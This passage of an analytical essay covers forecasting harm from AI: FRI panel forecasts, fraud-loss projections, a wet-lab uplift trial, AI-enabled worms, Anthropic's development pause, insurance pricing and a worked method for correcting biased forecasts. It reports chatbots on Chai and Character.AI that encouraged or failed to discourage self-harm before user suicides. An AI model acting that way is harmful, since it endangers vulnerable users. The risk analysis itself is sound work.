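Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI capabilities would improve, while election analysts expected harm too soon. These errors are compatible because a score on a mathematics test depends mainly on the model, but harm also depends on who uses it, whether they can reach victims and what defences they meet. The British analysts had noticed this difference in 2023, when they were almost certain that better models would appear but called it "unclear" how far these would improve practical applications by 2025.

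The panel's questions about harm are still open. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's May and June 2026 forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that, if such an event happened, it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

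Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deciding whether AI "drove" an event could be difficult. For example, careful judges might disagree about whether it drove the US strike on an Iranian school, in which an AI targeting system may have played a part.

The panel also forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI. The experts' median depended on how quickly AI improves by 2030.

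| Year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Growth at the 2025 rate would bring the total to about $26 billion in 2026, close to the slow forecast. Both columns contain forecasts of a published total, so they are much easier to check than Gartner's count of claims.

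Strict wording can exclude events that seem relevant. The same survey asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after it closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. The reason for excluding it was clear from the question's wording, though the decision may seem pedantic.

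### Chatbot companions

Few of these forecasters mentioned people forming harmful attachments to chatbots. The British paper listed six significant risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and instructions for making weapons. The World Economic Forum named job losses, military use, cyberattacks and bias. Neither listed the risk that a chatbot would encourage a lonely or suicidal user to self-harm.

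Researchers at DeepMind warned in 2021 that people might trust a chatbot too much if it seemed human. In March 2023, seven months before the British paper, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the Chai app. But officials still focused mostly on criminals and hostile states. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October.

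The official lists of harms did not include chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, so a forecaster who added up only the listed harms would have missed this one completely. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that it happened in 4 million conversations in 2025, which suggests that the omission mattered. The number of deaths is unknown, and many of these users were already at risk. The British analysts were nearly certain that unforeseen threats would emerge, and they were right, but their prediction did not identify a specific threat to prepare for.

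Forecasters asked what an attacker could do with AI, which probably explains why they missed these deaths, since none involved an attacker. Mitigation and slow adoption cannot explain why they missed them, because the harm grew and people took up chatbots very quickly.

### Comparison with Y2K and internet crime

The election warnings resemble the Y2K forecasts. People expected sudden disruption on known dates, and most of those dates passed quietly. In both cases forecasters seem to have overestimated how much damage a typical failure or fake would do. But repairs prevented real harm to banks and payrolls in 2000, while chatbot safeguards probably did little to protect voters in 2024.

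Fraud and chatbot companions look more like internet crime. Losses are growing year by year without a single catastrophe, and the crime that grew most was not the one Deloitte had emphasised. Few forecasts covered the harm from companions while it was small and poorly recorded, as was the case with ransomware in the 2010s. Like the trillion-dollar cybercrime figures, Gartner's forecast does not define what to count.

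Only six of the predictions about misuse and technical progress from 2023 have both a stated probability and a usable outcome. None gives a total in money or deaths, so they can't show whether forecasts of total AI harm tend to be too high or too low. The FBI normally publishes its yearly figures in April, so the panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses can first be checked in spring 2027.

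## How to adjust a forecast of AI incident harm

Banks, insurers and governments have to plan for harm from AI before anyone can check most of the forecasts. The record of older technologies can help them adjust a new forecast, in seven steps:

1. Fix the quantity, place and period.
2. Split the total into exposed systems, failure rate, loss per failure and share not prevented.
3. Replace assumed failure rates with measured ones.
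4. State which mitigation the forecast assumes.
5. Correct for the average error of similar past forecasts.
6. Widen the range to match how much those errors varied.
7. Estimate the chance and cost of a catastrophe separately.

The order matters, because a forecaster cannot correct for past error until she knows which mitigation her forecast assumes.

### Choosing a quantity and splitting it up

The easiest forecasts to check use a number that somebody already publishes, such as the losses that victims report to the FBI. Forecasts that combine several kinds of harm are hard even to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Its definition of a catastrophe included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to democracy or privacy. The Fukushima nuclear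 accident meets the financial threshold, though it killed far fewer than a million people. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, so two experts who both answered 20% could have had very different events in mind.

A forecaster should also write her counting rule into the forecast, because official definitions can change before the forecast date. An early version of New York's RAISE Act tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced that test with California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

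In this invented example, a forecaster wants to know how much US businesses will lose in 2028 through mistakes by AI agents. She expects them to run 5 million agents, assumes that 20% will make a costly mistake during the year, and puts the average loss at $50,000. If nobody adds new safeguards, the total is:

5,000,000 × 20% × $50,000 = $50 billion

Written this way, the forecast has an obvious weak point in the 20%, which is a guess. She can at least estimate the number of agents from sales and the average loss from early cases.

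### Replacing assumed failure rates with measured ones

Suppose a forecaster follows 1,000 randomly chosen agents for a year and 40 of them make a costly mistake. The failure rate is then 4%, and her forecast falls from $50 billion to $10 billion.

A real trial produced a correction of about the same size. Active Site, a non-profit, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three core tasks, and randomly chose which of them could use language models as well as the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters had expected. The table gives the share of novices completing all three tasks.

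| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecast for novices with AI was five times too high, a log error of 0.72. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. The trial was small and only about four people (5.2%) succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 13%, but even 13% is less than half of what the forecasters expected.

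The same people had also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

They were probably right not to divide the risk by five, because outbreaks can also start with a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker, and the trial measured neither. When a trial measures a rate, forecasters should use it to replace only the assumption that the trial tested.

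It also goes out of date. Active Site used models from the summer of 2025, and the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the study in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They said that if a repeat found AI users succeeding five times as often as those without AI, they would raise their estimate of the risk of an outbreak to 0.7%.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

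The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, is a good example of how to state which mitigations a forecast assumes. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained particular abilities, and then how they would change if companies and governments adopted particular safeguards.

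| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their models' weights private and block attempts to bypass the models' refusals. The other was a law requiring firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about 90% of the extra risk from AI. A government can see which forecast applies to it if it has passed the screening law, or how much the law might reduce its risk if it has not.

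The capability conditions worked less well. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' figures, the forecast should then have been 1.5%. But Active Site's trial that summer found no sign that AI helped novices with lab work. A high score on a written test seems to have been a poor indicator of practical help, so it is better to make a forecast conditional on something closer to the harm, such as the result of a trial like Active Site's.

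Saeri and colleagues also asked for two sets of forecasts, covering the five years to 2030. Experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities if organisations added no new AI safeguards, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". For catastrophe from competition between AI developers, the chances were about 17% and 7%. The researchers deliberately kept the description short because they feared that a specific budget would distort the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. If governments pass some safety laws and reject others, it will be unclear which forecast to check.

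*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates harm in dollars, starting from the record of worms that damage data. Two such attacks since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, each cost at least $1 billion, which implies a 13% chance of an attack that large each year and an expected loss of around $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti then asked about 20 security experts and superforecasters to forecast total damage in 2026 under two conditions. In the baseline, AI would stop improving. In the other, AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the powerful code that such worms need, and anyone could download the model without safeguards.

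The median expert's forecast rose from $15 billion in the baseline to $67 billion with the more capable AI, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti found the baseline answers implausible because they were about ten times the $1 billion a year implied by the record. The ratios, about 4.5 for experts and 3.3 for superforecasters, may be more useful than the amounts. Multiplying the $1 billion by these ratios gives $3.3 billion to $4.5 billion a year, which fits their separate estimate that such AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion.

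Neither forecast can be properly tested, because AI did not stop improving and, by mid-2026, nobody had released a model that clearly met the other condition. A forecaster who wants to score their forecasts later should include at least one condition that is likely to come true.

### Correcting for past error

The forecaster of agents' mistakes now forecasts $10 billion of harm without new safeguards. Suppose she finds five similar past forecasts, made by people who had also measured their failure rates. If they had guessed the rates, correcting for their errors would adjust her forecast for a mistake she has already fixed. All the numbers in this calculation are invented. The five log errors have a mean of 0.6, which means the forecasts were typically four times too high, and a standard deviation of 0.8.

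She should not simply divide by four, because five such scattered errors could average 0.6 partly by luck. Before looking at them, she thought forecasts of this kind were as likely to run low as high. She gave their typical bias a spread of 0.4 around zero, which means about a two-in-three chance that it was within a factor of 2.5 in either direction. The weight she should give to the past cases is:

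weight = prior spread² / (prior spread² + spread of errors²/number of cases)

= 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.8²/5)

= 0.16/0.288 ≈ 0.56

Her correction is 0.56 × 0.6, or about 0.33 on the log scale. She divides the forecast by 10^0.33, or about 2.15, which gives $4.6 billion. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the average of a small sample towards what the analyst expected beforehand.

The range has to cover both the usual scatter of individual forecasts and her remaining doubt about the bias:

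√(0.8² + 0.4² × (1 − 0.56)) ≈ 0.84

If log errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Here, that distance is 1.39 on the base-10 log scale, or a factor of about 24 in each direction, so the forecaster's 90% range runs from about $190 million to $113 billion.

The next table keeps the same average and spread but changes the number of past cases.

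| Past cases | Weight on them | Divide the forecast by | 90% range each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.3 | Factor of 28 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 2.15 | Factor of 24 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 3.2 | Factor of 22 |

Adding more past forecasts makes the correction larger but hardly narrows the range. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much errors vary from one forecast to another, and more forecasts with equally scattered errors can't remove it.

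### Counting mitigation once

The calculation so far treats all past error as overstatement. But if the five past forecasts estimated the harm that would occur without mitigation, some of the error arose because people then prevented part of that harm.

Suppose mitigation explains half of the average error, or 0.3. The other 0.3 is overstatement. Multiplying it by the same weight of 0.56 gives a correction of 0.17, or a factor of 1.47. The forecast of unmitigated harm becomes $6.8 billion. If new safeguards will prevent half of that, the forecast of actual harm is $3.4 billion.

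The full correction of 2.15 already includes the effect of past mitigation, so dividing the $10 billion by 2.15 and then halving the result for the new safeguards counts mitigation twice. That calculation gives $2.3 billion, which is about a third too low.

A forecaster with no idea which safeguards are coming could use the full correction on its own. This gives $4.6 billion, a forecast of actual harm if people respond roughly as they did before. It is higher than $3.4 billion because the formula treats the past mitigation as partly luck too.

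Dividing past error between overstatement and mitigation is often guesswork, as it was for Y2K. If all the past error was overstatement, $2.3 billion would be correct. If all of it was mitigation, the unmitigated forecast would stay at $10 billion and the answer would be $5 billion. The guess changes the result by a factor of about two, which is small compared with a range that extends by a factor of 24 in each direction.

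### How strongly people respond to warnings about AI

In the example, safeguards prevent half the harm, but nobody has measured that share for AI. The best recent evidence is about how much developers will slow down.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, for its next model by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve security and alignment. The delay was therefore a response to expected harm.

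The six-week delay probably had a small effect on timing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company's other research continued during the delay, which helps explain why the estimate is only a few days.

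Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that continuing to do this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

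These delays would prevent rather different amounts of harm. Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive on 1 January and do the same damage every day. Delaying it by two and a half days would prevent less than 1% of that year's harm, while delaying it by 126 days would prevent about 35%. Some of that harm would still occur in a later year.

But a delay can prevent more harm than these figures indicate if developers use it to make models safer, as Anthropic said it intended to. Nobody has estimated how much harm six weeks of security and alignment work will prevent.

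Restricting access to a model may be a stronger response. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, to only about 150 vetted organisations that defend computer systems. The median respondents in Halstead and Righetti's survey expected the risk from worms to be lower if models were private and had safeguards than if anyone could download them. They also expected a four-month head start for defenders to reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed about the size of both effects. Some doubted that four months would be long enough. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a security update, though more recent data show Windows users installing updates much faster.

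Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think making them that small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. This disagreement about how much mitigation can achieve is a reason to publish conditional forecasts. In the invented example, the forecaster could publish $6.8 billion with no new safeguards, $5.1 billion if new safeguards prevent a quarter of the harm, and $3.4 billion if they prevent half.

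### Objections to using older technologies

There are few past cases to learn from, and the formula gives a small sample less weight. But real cases are also more scattered than the invented ones. The scored forecasts of harm have average log errors of about 2.7 for Y2K, 1.3 for internet crime, −0.1 for reactors and −1.7 for the Space Shuttle. The average across the four technologies is 0.57, close to the invented 0.6, but their spread is 1.9. With the same prior, they would get a weight of only 0.15. The forecaster would divide her forecast by 1.2, and her 90% range would extend by a factor of more than 1,000 each way.

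A range that wide is almost useless, so she needs cases closer to her own, such as forecasts of fraud losses checked against official reports. Even five close cases would give only a rough estimate of the spread. The range of a factor of 24 each way assumes the spread is exactly 0.8. Allowing for uncertainty in the spread would widen the range to a factor of about 60.

Analysts also disagree about which past technologies resemble AI. Suppose one analyst compares AI with technologies whose forecasts had an average log error of 0.6, and another chooses technologies with an average of −0.3. If each uses five cases and the other assumptions are unchanged, the first cuts a $10 billion forecast to $4.6 billion and the second raises it to $14.7 billion. These results differ by a factor of about three, which is well within either analyst's range. The analysts can publish both results without settling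 which reference class is right.

Y2K is an imperfect comparison for AI because AI has no fixed deadline for repairs and no date after which the risk has passed. A forecast of AI harm therefore needs a stated period. Internet crime is often a better comparison because it also continues from year to year.

Attackers also adapt, as British card fraudsters did when chips made shop fraud harder. Many risk models do not allow for this. Jakub Krys, who works on such models at SaferAI, accepts that being static is probably their biggest drawback, and he is unsure how behaviour will change after the first attack of the kind they describe. Defenders adapt too, and major worms released by individual hackers, which appeared regularly from 1998 to 2005, then became rarer as security improved. A forecaster should therefore make an assumption about how much safeguards will reduce harm once attackers have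 responded, and revise it when the first real attacks occur.

Rapid progress in AI is a more serious problem, because it can make a measured rate obsolete within months. Halstead and Righetti's median expert expected the hacking ability in their worm scenario to arrive in 2031 or 2032, but by mid-2026 they could not rule out that a freely available version of Mythos would already meet the condition. If past forecasters usually overestimated harm but forecasters of AI's abilities underestimate them, an automatic discount could make a good forecast worse. The best protection is to forecast only a year or two ahead and repeat the tests on each new generation of models.

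Finally, programmers could fix a Y2K fault permanently, but AI models keep making mistakes, and companies keep replacing old models with new ones. Michael von Gablenz of the insurer Munich Re says that even the best model "will always have a probability of making mistakes". The share of harm that safeguards prevent therefore needs a new estimate every year.

These objections weaken the case for any particular discount, but they don't justify using the original forecast without adjustment, because that means assuming it has no bias. An analyst who finds no past case relevant can set the correction to zero, but she still needs a wide range around the forecast.

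### Insurers and risk modellers

Insurers and risk modellers both estimate losses from AI, but insurers can also limit their own losses. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe "absolute AI exclusions", under which an insurer refuses any claim involving AI. The insurer Berkley has added them to several kinds of liability policy. An insurer doesn't need a forecast to exclude AI claims, so an exclusion is evidence that the insurer finds the risk hard to price, not that it expects a particular amount of harm.

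Other insurers do set a price. Munich Re and Greenlight Re cover losses from errors by AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Testudo, a start-up working with the Lloyd's of London market, analyses US lawsuits to see where generative AI creates liability. It told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour, based on the customer's business and which AI model the customer uses. The evidence behind such prices is still thin, because researchers at George Washington University have linked AI incidents to only a little over 150 US lawsuits in five years.

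Many older insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) explains that this "silent" cover leaves insurers and policyholders unsure who would pay for a loss. Lloyd's had a similar problem with cyberattacks, and in 2019 it told insurers to state whether their policies covered such attacks. Until insurers do the same for AI, a total of claims labelled as AI will miss some of the AI losses that insurers pay for.

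Insurers worry most about many customers relying on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million (invented figures). The expected loss is $10 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, the total will almost never exceed about $20 million. If all the firms use one model that fails for everyone at once, each year has a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. Munich Re has illustrated this danger with a November 2025 outage at a large technology provider, which cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

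Quantitative risk modellers start from a possible attack rather than from claims. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides an attack into steps and draws on threat reports, past cases and experts to estimate the risk when attackers use little or no AI. It then uses AI systems' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much AI raises each part of the risk. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines the results.

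Forecasters could instead ask experts only for the total. The LessWrong discussion *Quantitative AI risk assessment* includes a defence of the longer method, which estimates each factor separately, on the grounds that an explicit model shows where the risk comes from and what experts disagree about. This helps anyone choosing safeguards, but it does not make the total more accurate, because errors in the factors multiply. In Halstead and Righetti's model, the 90% ranges still spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

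An insurer finds out fairly soon if its forecast was wrong, and it can raise its prices the next year if claims were higher than expected. Its claims are good evidence of the loss per failure, but only for harm that it covers. Modellers can consider attacks that have never happened and safeguards that nobody has tried, but they may wait years to test their forecasts. In the agents example, the forecaster could take her $50,000 average loss from claims and use a risk model to estimate what new safeguards would prevent.

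### Why catastrophes need their own estimate

Companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes cumulative harm through many smaller ones, as GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out. A forecast of total harm has to include both, but a discount learned from ordinary losses can't be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

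The discount is based on an average of log errors, which can't include a predicted catastrophe that never happened because its log error is undefined. Forecasts of catastrophes and estimates of losses also go wrong for different reasons. A few extreme survey answers can inflate an estimate of fraud losses, but they have no bearing on whether a reactor will melt down.

Applying the discount would have made some important forecasts worse. The Reactor Safety Study's estimated rate of core melts was already three to five times too low, and dividing it by 2.15 would have made it six to eleven times too low. The Shuttle managers' estimate was already more than a thousand times too low, so discounting it would have been even worse. Warnings of an imminent cyber catastrophe erred in the other direction, but by the 3/n rule, decades without one are still consistent with a substantial yearly risk.

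Direct evidence about each type of catastrophe is more useful. GovAI, a research organisation, has studied two kinds of cyberattack that could do $100 billion of damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack on the grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do that much damage. That is 10,000 times the disruption caused by any cyberattack on a grid so far. The main obstacle seems to be running such a large operation, rather than any single technical problem that AI might solve.

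A worm that caused $100 billion in damage would be a smaller step from past events. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage, although its creators had designed it to limit the harm to Ukraine. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think modest changes to either program could have raised the damage to around $100 billion. Applying the same discount to both scenarios would ignore the best evidence for distinguishing between them.

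The assumed pace of AI progress can also change a forecast far more than discounting it by a factor of about two. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the period to 2030, the median expert gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, more than twelve times as high.

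Separating catastrophes also fixes a problem with the wide range in the agents example. The median forecast was $3.4 billion, but the range extends so much further above the median than below it, in dollars, that the average is about $22 billion. More than half of that average comes from a 4% chance of losses above $100 billion. The formula produces this 4% by extrapolating from the errors of five ordinary forecasts, none of which contains any information about a disaster of that size.

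The forecaster should therefore limit the ordinary part of her forecast to losses below $100 billion, which reduces its average to about $10 billion. She can then use separate evidence to add the expected loss from catastrophes. If that evidence suggested a 0.5% chance of a $500 billion disaster in 2028 (also invented), it would add $2.5 billion. She should publish the probability and the cost as well as their product, because a firm that could afford $2.5 billion might not survive its share of $500 billion.
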